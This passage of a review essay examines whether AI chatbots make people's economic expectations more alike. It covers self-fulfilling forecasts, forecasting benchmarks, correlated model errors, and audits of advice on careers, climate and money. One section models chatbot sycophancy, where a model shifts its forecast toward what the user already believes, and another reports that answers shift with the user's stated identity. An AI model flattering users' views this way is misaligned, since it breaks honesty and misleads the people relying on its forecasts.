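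In the same model, however, better ways of pooling what people have learned always raise welfare and make collapse less likely. A chatbot may explain how interest rates work and also tell the user what to buy. By this logic, the explanation should encourage people to learn, while the instruction should discourage them.

People can also stop relying on advice that fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copied knowledge becomes outdated when too few people learn for themselves. The paradox remained when they added an AI that tracks the population's average, but disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. For forecasts, this requires people to notice the failure, which is much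 easier with next month's petrol price than with the job market in ten years.

### When the expectation changes the outcome

All these models assume a truth that exists whatever people believe. Economic forecasts often lack one. If people expect layoffs, they may save more, shops sell less, and firms lay people off. Economists call a trigger for this kind of belief a "sunspot" if it matters only because people think that it does. (As Morris and Shin note, William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the 19th century, believed that the real ones did affect farming.)

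Suppose that for each extra percentage point of unemployment people expect, they cut spending enough to raise actual unemployment by half a point. A forecast that raises expected unemployment by two points then raises actual unemployment by one. If people next expect the level they have just seen, the effect halves with every round and dies out. If each expected point caused more than one actual point, expected and actual unemployment would keep rising until something else stopped them. If a chatbot helped cause a recession by predicting one, its prediction would look accurate afterwards.

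Robert Shiller, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, applied this idea to jobs in a *New York Times* essay of 22 June 2026. When millions of people make decisions based on negative expectations, he wrote, "there is a risk that fear can actually help birth the reality". *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his main historical case, the Great Depression. Only about 2% of American households owned stock in 1929, so the stock market crash can't explain the Depression. In Shiller's account, sudden uncertainty about future income made people stop spending, which deepened the slump.

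In a Quinnipiac poll that Roytburg cites, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026. But the Yale Budget Lab looked at the jobs most exposed to AI and found no significant shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. This suggests that expectations of job losses have grown faster than the losses themselves, but it can't show whether those expectations are self-fulfilling. If frightened households cut spending on everything, jobs could disappear across the economy without much change in the mix.

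Shiller's history also gives some reason for doubt. Journalists called the 1957–58 downturn the "Automation Recession", but later accounts described it as an ordinary dip. Fear of machines was widespread then too, but no lasting collapse in employment followed.

Shiller blames the leaders of AI companies for spreading the fear. His argument, as Roytburg reports it, doesn't involve chatbots, but chatbots could spread the same story to people who never read the interviews, or weaken it by citing the Budget Lab. Shiller also cites a study finding that Franklin Roosevelt's 1935 fireside chat raised spending in cities where more people could hear it on the radio. A common source can therefore change many people's spending in a helpful direction.

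Some expectations are instead self-defeating. In the survey by Grigoli and colleagues, American households that came to expect more inflation planned to spend less. If a chatbot's forecast of high inflation led many households to cut their spending, weaker demand would tend to hold prices down and make the forecast less accurate.

### What could keep people apart

Personalization reduces the error that a chatbot's users share. If the model learns separately from each user, one person's mistake doesn't spread to the others. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* argues that this merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and in its model a single user and a personal LLM can still lock in on a false belief. But the condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other more than itself. Different users would also settle on different mistakes, so their expectations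 would still differ and some of the errors would cancel in the average.

Sycophancy can stop convergence or reverse it. Suppose a chatbot's neutral forecast is 3% inflation, but it shifts its answer a share *s* of the way towards what the user already expects. If users give its answer a weight of 0.3, the standard deviation of their expectations is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.3*s*. With no sycophancy, it falls by 30%. When *s* is 0.5, it falls by 15%, and when *s* is 1, each user hears their own view and nothing changes except perhaps their confidence. When *s* is 1.5, the chatbot exaggerates the user's view and the standard deviation rises by 15%. Experiments on conversations can show which of these cases is realistic.

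Chatbots also make unfamiliar views easy to find. A car owner whose friends all expect prices to soar can ask for the best argument that prices will fall and get it in seconds. The effect on the variety of views depends on what the chatbot replaces. If people previously took their views from one newspaper or a few like-minded friends, even a chatbot that offers a fairly narrow range of views could widen what they consider. But if it offers everyone the same three arguments, it could widen what each person considers and still make the population more alike. Where people would otherwise have relied on their own shopping, the chatbot replaces a source of variety that no single answer can supply, because different shoppers see different prices.

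## Tests of chatbot forecasts against what happened

Whether a shared source does good or harm depends largely on how accurate it is and whether rival sources make the same mistakes. Researchers measure both by asking LLMs questions about the future and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. The results depend on the kind of system. A plain chatbot answers a question in one reply, perhaps after a web search. A purpose-built forecasting system is a program that calls on LLMs many times before it gives a number. For example, the system from the start-up Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning and produce the final figure.

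The best systems built for forecasting now forecast about as well as the best people. In the July 2026 results reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind matched superforecasters within the margin of error. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that they were ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress.

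*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison because the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the Institute has to extrapolate how those people would do on today's questions. The Institute concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have scored very well on these questions.

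The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the 2026 results.

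Plain chatbots are somewhat behind the top entrants in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which give a model a standard prompt and a summary of recent news. At least one of these had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament. In the spring 2026 tournament, which Wilson (2026) analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, none reached the top ten and only one made the top 20. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tournaments, puts the gap at about nine months of progress, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts it at about six.

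Even the simple bots always get fresh news and combine five attempts into each forecast, advantages that an ordinary user may lack. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. Still, LLMs have overtaken the public on ForecastBench, where the median member of the public once ranked second only to the superforecasters but had dropped to 22nd place by October 2025.

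Language models also do well where there is no market price to copy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models and people ranked new ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the eventual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best human expert and 0.19 for a crowd of paid online participants. The confidence intervals were wide, and Gemini's lead over the best expert fell just short of statistical significance.

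A year ago, models did markedly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and the experts Alexander interviewed expect only gradual improvement. People often ask for advice in this form, as when the car owner wants to know what will happen if they wait. Forecasters of both kinds have also underestimated AI itself. Last summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems this year, and it has since done so.

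### Whether rival chatbots make the same mistakes

Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each question had been open to at least 20 forecasters and had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models read each question and some background, then replied with a probability. They could not search the web or explain their reasoning.

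| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average lean towards "yes", in percentage points | 12 | 7 | 14 | – |

The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the highest was 0.82, between Claude and GPT-4o. Spiro compares this average with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people in a crowd, and describes the three models as effectively "a single oracle with noise".

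All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average. The overestimate was about 25 percentage points on technology questions but only 7 or 8 on geopolitics and economics, although the technology figure comes from 24 questions. A plausible cause is that question writers tend to ask whether something striking will happen before a deadline, and it usually doesn't. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots therefore includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo. Spiro's prompt had no such reminder, and adding one might have reduced the overestimate.

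When a model from 2025 is tested on a question from 2019, the answer may be in its training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage. They distinguish it from feature leakage, where the material supplied with the question reveals the outcome, as when a search for old news returns a page updated later. Telling the model to disregard what it learned in training doesn't help much. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore outcomes in their training data and models whose training data did not include them.

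Spiro treated a question as leaked if all three models were right and put the probability above 95% or below 5%. Removing these 154 questions, 27% of the total, left the error correlation almost unchanged at 0.78 but sharply reduced the models' accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini scored barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

The check is crude. It throws out easy questions that the models may have answered without having been exposed to the answer, which makes them look worse on the rest. It also misses any answer that only one or two of the models had been exposed to.

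Asking about events that took place after the training text ended is a cleaner method. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models and two from the Chinese Qwen family on questions from the betting site Polymarket. The correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on about 1,100 events from before the cut-off and 0.62 on a similar number from after it. So the leakage of outcomes into the training text seems to have hidden some of the shared error instead of creating it. A likely reason is that the models had memorized different outcomes but gave similarly cautious forecasts for events they had not memorized.

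Changing providers gave some independence, but not much. After the cut-off, the correlation was 0.75 among the Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure for questions where models had to estimate an unfamiliar quantity. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between two answers from the same model. In that experiment, however, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

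Spiro's models are old and much less accurate than current ones, but newer models' forecasts still resemble one another. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four frontier agents forecast all 104 matches. They made similar predictions and did not beat the betting market, though they differed in how well their stated confidence matched their results. It is harder to say whether newer models still lean towards "yes", because scores in forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and a bot can lose the same number of points by guessing too high or too low.

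The models seem to share fewer errors with human bettors than with each other. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of each model's errors and the size of the market's. The comparison is loose because these figures come from different questions and a slightly different measure than the Polymarket ones. If it holds, a person who knows the market's forecast may learn something new from a chatbot, but would learn less from adding a second chatbot.

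### Why rival chatbots also disagree

In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, LLaMA and Mistral the same headlines from 2023 and 2024 about American companies. They asked each model to say whether the news was good or bad for the company's share price over the next day, week and month, and to score it from 0 to 100. They set the models to give their most likely answer, so very little of the variation in answers came from chance.

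One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture. Four models rated this good news for the next day, citing better finances, while the OpenAI and Google models rated it bad, citing lost revenue. For the next month, the OpenAI and Google models switched to good, Mistral switched to bad, and the other three gave no definite answer.

Across all the headlines, the standard deviation between providers was 12% to 39% of the average answer, depending on the measure. These percentages need careful reading, because adding ten points to every score would shrink them without bringing any two models closer. Cheng and colleagues also extracted the chains of cause and effect from the models' short explanations. Models that disagreed either picked out different causes from the same headline or drew different conclusions from the same cause. Each provider's style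 of reasoning was fairly stable, so people using different chatbots would get consistently different readings of the news.

Both results can be true because an error correlation measures something other than agreement. Take two invented chatbots that forecast four events.

| Event | Did it happen? | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 70% | 50% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
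| 2 | Yes | 40% | 60% | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 50% | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 60% | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The chatbots differ by 20 points every time, and their forecasts correlate at only 0.24. Yet their errors correlate at 0.91, because the outcomes vary more from one to the next than the chatbots differ from each other. Part of Spiro's correlation of 0.77 must also come from variation in the outcomes, so it is poor evidence that the models gave the same answers.

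The tasks also differ in whether they have an obvious base rate. For a question such as "Will this bill pass by June?", the base rate is how often such bills pass, and models that have learned it will start from roughly the same estimate. A headline about AMC has no obvious base rate, and next-day share prices are close to unpredictable, so a model's answer depends on which story about the company it defaults to.

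The test for homogenization is whether chatbots differ from one another less than people do, and on long-run investment returns they differ much less. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' expectations for the US stock market over ten years with those of retail investors. The standard deviation was 3.96 percentage points among the investors and 0.87 among the models. For funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds, it was 4.88 among investors and 0.71 among models.

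Investors expected ESG funds to return 5.2% a year and the market as a whole to return 7.1%, whereas the models forecast that the ESG funds would do better. If investors adopted the models' figures, their expectations would differ less from one another's and they would rank the two investments in the opposite order, even if each investor used a different chatbot.

### Forecasts of returns and inflation

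Share prices are a popular test because people's mistakes in predicting them are well documented. Investors tend to extrapolate, expecting stocks that have just risen to keep rising, although over a few weeks individual stocks are more likely to reverse. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the task from 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week. The model saw twelve weeks of returns without names or dates, so it couldn't recall what happened next. It also extrapolated, and the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse than those it ranked lower.

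GPT-4o's forecasts were also too optimistic and too confident. For 500 randomly chosen stocks and months, it forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%, while the actual average was 1.12%. It gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time but did so only 69% of the time. Most of the misses were stocks whose returns were above the range. Ranges based on each stock's own past returns would have contained the result 78% of the time.

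These tendencies were hard to remove by prompting. Chen and colleagues tried asking the model to reason step by step and warning it about behavioural biases. Their most effective method, asking GPT-4o to reflect on a well-known paper about extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions, reduced extrapolation by only about 30%.

Other companies' models showed the same pattern. When they forecast the whole market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 0.67. GPT-4o's stock rankings correlated with people's at only 0.28. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that the models' forecasts resemble each other more than they resemble those of the investors who would consult them.

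The particular models in these tests are now out of date, but at least some tests have found the same extrapolation in later ones. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a model put a weight of 0.394 on the latest month's return. If one stock beat another by 10 percentage points last month, the model's forecast for the next month was about 4 points higher for that stock, other things being equal. The paper proposes further training as the remedy. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests models on artificial series, where the researchers set how much each value depends on the last one and can compare this with what a model's forecasts imply. Xu and colleagues see no established evidence that LLMs extend a series of numbers better than specialized statistical models. The advantage of LLMs, where they have one, is in reading news that isn't yet reflected in the numbers.

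Anesti and colleagues ran the inflation test at the Bank of England. They told GPT-3.5 to answer the Bank's survey on prices as a member of the British public with a given age, income, region and type of home. The prompt for February 2023 supplied recent figures, including food inflation of 17% and energy inflation of 88%. Both figures were far outside anything in the model's training text, which covered decades when inflation averaged 2.6%.

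GPT-3.5's average answers were close to both the household survey and the official statistics for the present and near future, and the differences between income groups and between owners and renters resembled the real ones. Like people, it reacted strongly to food prices, although food makes up only about a tenth of the index. But its individual answers matched those of the real respondents poorly, and its sensitivity to particular prices had kinks that no sensible theory of inflation would predict.

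Current models with web search do much better, at least at estimating present conditions. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models estimate sixteen American indicators, including consumer prices and unemployment, every hour for six months. The models had to answer before the official figures came out, so they could not have seen them. The researchers weighted errors by how strongly surprises in each indicator had previously moved share prices. By that measure, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and the researchers found no sign in three tests that the models had copied the consensus. Results for individual indicators varied widely.

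These estimates are *nowcasts*, which concern a month or quarter that is under way or just over. The car owner wants to know next year's inflation, which is harder to predict, and a tie with the professionals would be worth less there because they are often wrong about it too. Some evidence on numeric forecasts in general is encouraging. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bot team did better than the professionals on numeric questions but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. However, there were only 21 numeric questions of the main type.

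### From a model's errors to a user's

A biased forecast can still make the person who reads it less biased. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, a chatbot says 32%, and a user had been thinking 50%. If the user moves 39% of the way to the chatbot's answer, the learning rate that professional forecasters showed with inflation, they end up at about 43%, which is an improvement. A skilled forecaster who started at 22% and did the same would end up at 26% and be worse off. Spiro's lean of 7 to 14 points says nothing about which case is more common, because that depends on what the users believed beforehand. (He also looked for a pull on Metaculus's forecasters and did not detect one.)

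The tests also leave out most features of an ordinary chat. Spiro required a number and allowed no explanation, and Chen and colleagues opened a fresh session for every query to keep earlier conversations from affecting the answers. This is the right way to measure a model, but a real user might get three paragraphs of considerations on both sides, with a range instead of a number, and remember only the part that fitted what they already thought.

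The questions are also not much like the ones people ask chatbots. Metaculus's spring tournament included questions on how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Tournament organizers need questions that resolve within months and have answers nobody can dispute. A model that forecasts these well may or may not give good advice on decisions such as whether to train as a translator.

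## Audits of what chatbots say about technology, climate, careers and money

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as what to study or how to invest, have no outcome that a forecasting tournament could score, so researchers audit the answers instead. They ask many models a fixed set of questions and sort the answers into categories, for instance by whether a list of careers includes one in AI. Sometimes they can compare the answers with official records, such as data on what jobs pay. But no record shows how often a good adviser would recommend a career in AI. Without such a benchmark, researchers can measure how often chatbots give an answer but can't tell whether that is too often.

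Most auditors query models through a programming interface, which is fast and cheap enough to collect thousands of answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that this tests a copy of the chatbot that may differ from the product people use, and recommends at least a small manual audit of that product. Auditors must also decide how much randomness to allow in the answers. Turning it off makes results easier to repeat, but leaving it on and asking the same question 50 times shows how much one model's answers vary.

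### Careers and technology

Chatbots often recommend AI, even to people who haven't mentioned it. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of five recommendations. The 100 prompts covered four subjects and were plain questions such as "What are the top 5 career paths right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place.

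| Subject | Lists that include AI | Average position of the highest AI item, where there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99% | 1.0 |
| Study | 99% | 1.1 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.7 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.3 |
| All | 75% | 1.2 |

Trabelsi and colleagues call this *prominence*, and reserve *bias* for estimates that favour AI more than official records justify. AI may belong in many of these lists. The wording of the prompts probably also affected how often it appeared. All of them asked for the top, best or most promising current options, and the researchers cite other work in which such wording led models to recommend AI more often. Someone who tells a chatbot that they like working outdoors might get a very different list.

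A test for bias used US government records of jobs that employers wanted to fill with skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas. It compared 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs matched by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. When asked to estimate the salaries, the models overestimated those of the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and those of the other jobs by 3.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

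AI jobs might differ from the others in ways the records leave out, so the researchers ran a second test that changed only the job title. Across 495 matched pairs, an AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%. In the records, the AI salaries in these pairs were only 2.7% higher, so the models apparently overstated a real premium.

The benchmark, though, is the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for an occupation in a particular area, and employers may pay more. If they pay a larger premium for AI skills than the standard rates reflect, the models' estimates are closer to real pay than they appear.

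A third test compared AI degree programmes only with those in closely related fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity, to rule out a general bias in favour of high technology. The models received a description of each programme and the number of degrees and certificates it had awarded the year before, if a record existed. They then estimated the number for the current year. Relative to the true counts, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for programmes in the related fields.

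This result is less precise than the one for salaries, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the excess was only 15%, which suggests that the models overstate most when the least data is available.

A student might ask about pay and the popularity of a subject before choosing a degree, so these errors could change aspirations as well as expectations. Checking with a second chatbot would probably not reveal them, because every model Trabelsi and colleagues tested erred in AI's favour. If many students followed the advice, more graduates would compete for the same jobs, which could push salaries further below the chatbots' estimates.

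The cause of the bias is uncertain. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the training text links AI with growth, and that instructions telling a model it is an AI assistant may strengthen the bias, but they tested neither idea.

Older models also rated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks as well as a person, more favourably than people did. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) gave a questionnaire about AGI to seven models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The models scored between 3.32 and 4.12 out of 5, with GPT-4 the most positive, while three samples of people averaged 2.97. Google dropped the Bard name in early 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. They also measure attitudes rather than forecasts, and a chatbot that describes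 AGI warmly could still forecast that it is decades away.

### Climate

On climate, auditors have mostly looked at which remedies chatbots recommend. *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, by Hamish van der Ven, describes an audit in which he and his colleagues asked four chatbots the same questions about nine environmental challenges. The chatbots favoured cautious, incremental solutions. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same audit and adds that the chatbots rarely held investors responsible for environmental damage.

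Some of this preference seems to come from fine-tuning and preference training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared eight families of open models before and after that training, and also tested several other models. Each model answered 64 versions of a question about the best way to deal with climate change, 50 times per version, and the study sorted the remedies into 48 topics. After the training, models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social and political change or alternative economic systems far less often.

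Peter and colleagues report that large trained models were about 45 times more likely to mention renewable energy than small untrained ones. That figure is an odds ratio, so it exaggerates the change. If an untrained model mentions renewables in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 raises the share to about 83%, which is about eight times as high. If the share starts at 50%, it rises to about 98%, which is less than double.

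The format of the questions may also explain part of the result. Peter and colleagues asked for a "concrete" solution in one sentence, which favours answers that name a technology. The untrained models gave longer answers with room for several remedies. In one, the proposed solution was "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", followed by mentions of energy, transport and farming. The answer from the trained version of the same model was renewables and carbon capture.

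Nuclear power became rarer in the open models after training, but four newer models from major developers mentioned it much more often and also promoted carbon pricing more. Social and economic remedies remained scarce. Asking these models to brainstorm varied solutions first helped only a little, and most of their final answers still left such remedies out. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, stayed closer to the untrained models' range.

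Peter and colleagues also found this narrowing when they asked models about poverty and homelessness. Training made the models more likely to suggest retraining workers or a universal basic income, and less likely to suggest reforming pensions or the rules for landlords.

There is less evidence on the outlook that chatbots give, and it is older. Sommer and von Querfurth (2024), in *In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, asked the free version of ChatGPT in March 2023 to write a story on climate change, and regenerated the answer until nothing new appeared. Of the 14 stories, 13 ended well, usually after people cooperated and adopted clean technology. The stories attributed the problem to "humans" in general, and none mentioned capitalism or economic growth. But every story began with "Once upon a time", and fairy tales normally end happily, so a user who asked for a forecast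 might have received a much gloomier answer.

Kunkel and colleagues used a better benchmark, a representative 2024 survey of 2,552 Germans, and put 17 of its questions to 31 models. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both emotional concern about the environment and beliefs about it, and only four scored lower on both. The difference is modest, because 22 models were within one standard deviation of the public's average. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference.

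Most of these questions are about attitudes, such as whether people should accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. A few are closer to expectations, such as whether climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany. The scores combine both kinds of question, so a model with a high score doesn't necessarily predict more damage than the public does.

When the researchers asked what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, puts the damage at 300 euros. Models' answers can therefore show more concern than the public's and still put the cost below the agency's estimate.

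### Money

Choukhmane and colleagues went further than the other auditors by simulating the effects of following a chatbot's financial advice for a lifetime. They simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, using requests for financial advice from 952 American adults. For each simulated year, they picked a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered the request, and a second model converted the advice into dollar amounts. For example, the advice for one 22-year-old earning $29,480 became $6,633 in savings for that year. The simulation applied pay changes, job losses and market returns before moving to the next year.

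The advice would improve most people's finances by the standards of economic theory. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Over 99% of simulated people who followed the advice owned shares at some point, mostly through diversified funds. Nearly all had substantial savings by age 30, and they typically retired with more than $1 million.

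Such advice implies a forecast. Putting around 65% of one's savings into shares makes sense only if shares will probably earn more than safe assets, so people who follow the advice act on that expectation even if they have never thought about it. The advice would also make people's plans more alike. Only 6% of respondents mentioned emergency savings or other ready cash, but the topic appeared in 83% of the chatbot replies. Another chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, gave very similar advice overall.

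The models relied heavily on rules of thumb. About 31% of the saving rates they recommended were multiples of 10%, and more than 85% of withdrawals in retirement stayed within a popular limit of 4% of wealth a year, so retirees spent less than they should under the theory. People who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, although they had savings to draw on. These problems shrank when the researchers wrote the prompt themselves, listing all the relevant figures and assumptions and asking for professional advice, but few ordinary users would do this.

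The advice also depended on who wrote the request. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with requests from one group at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same.

| Whose requests | Wealth at 60 | Total saving | Average share in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower | No clear difference | 3.5 points lower |
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | 4.1% lower | No clear difference | 2.4 points lower |
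| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower | 4.3% lower | No clear difference |

The researchers tested why men and women received different advice by adding a random label, such as "I am a man", to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About a third of the difference in recommended share ownership came from the label's effect on the model, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. A better model could remove the label's effect, but the remaining difference would persist as long as men and women ask different questions.

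These gaps are small compared with how much the advice would change people's current finances, so it would probably still make people more alike. That assumes people follow the advice exactly, and only records of real portfolios can show whether they do. In the survey, 48% of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months, though people who take paid online surveys may be keener on such tools than most.

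### How alike open-ended answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest study of how similar chatbots' answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chat logs, and 15% of the queries asked for ideas. They put 100 of the queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same query averaged above 0.8.

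Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized this study's threshold for counting many different ideas as the same, also re-examined its best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had found two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In a fresh set of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% used the river. The weaver appeared in only 14%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. One answer dominated, but the models also produced others.

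Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is an old metaphor, and the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but excluded them because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them. This comparison will get harder as more people write with chatbots.

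Rewording the question made the most common idea appear less often, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. With the most effective prompts, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. A user who asks for something original is less likely to get the standard answer, but may not get a much wider range of ideas.

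A preference for one metaphor is harmless, and a motto doesn't change what anyone expects. The lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected are more relevant to people's plans. They are obviously alike even without a similarity score, since 99% of the start-up lists included AI, but two founders who both choose AI may still start very different companies.

### What real users add

People who ask for advice usually include details about themselves. In Choukhmane and colleagues' survey, respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and 65% included specific numbers. The prompts in Trabelsi and colleagues' audit were about ten words long and included no information about the person asking.

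A single personal detail about the user can change a chatbot's answer. Kunkel and colleagues told three models that the user was, for example, a chief financial officer or worked for an environmental group, and asked the survey questions again. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers moved by an average of 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers became greener when the models were told that the user worked for an environmental group, and less green when told that the user was an economic liberal. A chatbot that looks greener than the public in an audit may therefore give a sceptical user a much less green answer.

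The mood of a question may also affect a chatbot's answer. *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans* (Tai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster, reports that people tend to think positively about their own future and that three LLMs matched the emotion of their prompts. The researchers infer that chatbots may reinforce unrealistic optimism. The same matching could also deepen a worried person's pessimism. The evidence is slight (60 observations for people and 300 for the models), and it concerns the tone of the answers, not whether anyone believed them.

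Auditors may also be asking questions that few users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) includes climate questions from real chat logs. One user asked how succulent plants had evolved as the climate changed, and another asked for a summary of a paper on the carbon footprint of buildings. Neither asked for the best solution to climate change. If most users ask questions like these, they will encounter chatbots' usual remedies less often than the audits suggest, and mainly as background to other topics.

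Web search could change the answers too. Trabelsi and colleagues tested models without it, so a student whose chatbot looks up current salaries may get a better estimate. Peter and colleagues doubt that search removes the problem, because a model can keep favouring certain topics even when the pages it retrieves point to others.

Finally, audits usually stop after the chatbot's first reply. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, respondents wrote detailed requests but could not respond to the advice. In an ordinary conversation, someone who gets a list of careers with AI at the top can say they hate programming, and the next list may be quite different.

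## Experiments on how conversation with a chatbot changes beliefs

Researchers test whether a chatbot changes people's minds by running information experiments in which a conversation replaces the usual figure or article. Most of these experiments concern politics and measure attitudes, such as support for a higher minimum wage, rather than expectations. Experiments on inflation and forecasting use the same design to measure numerical expectations. The political experiments still give a good idea of how much a conversation can change people's views, and one of them also measured whether those views became more alike.

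### Chatbots told to persuade

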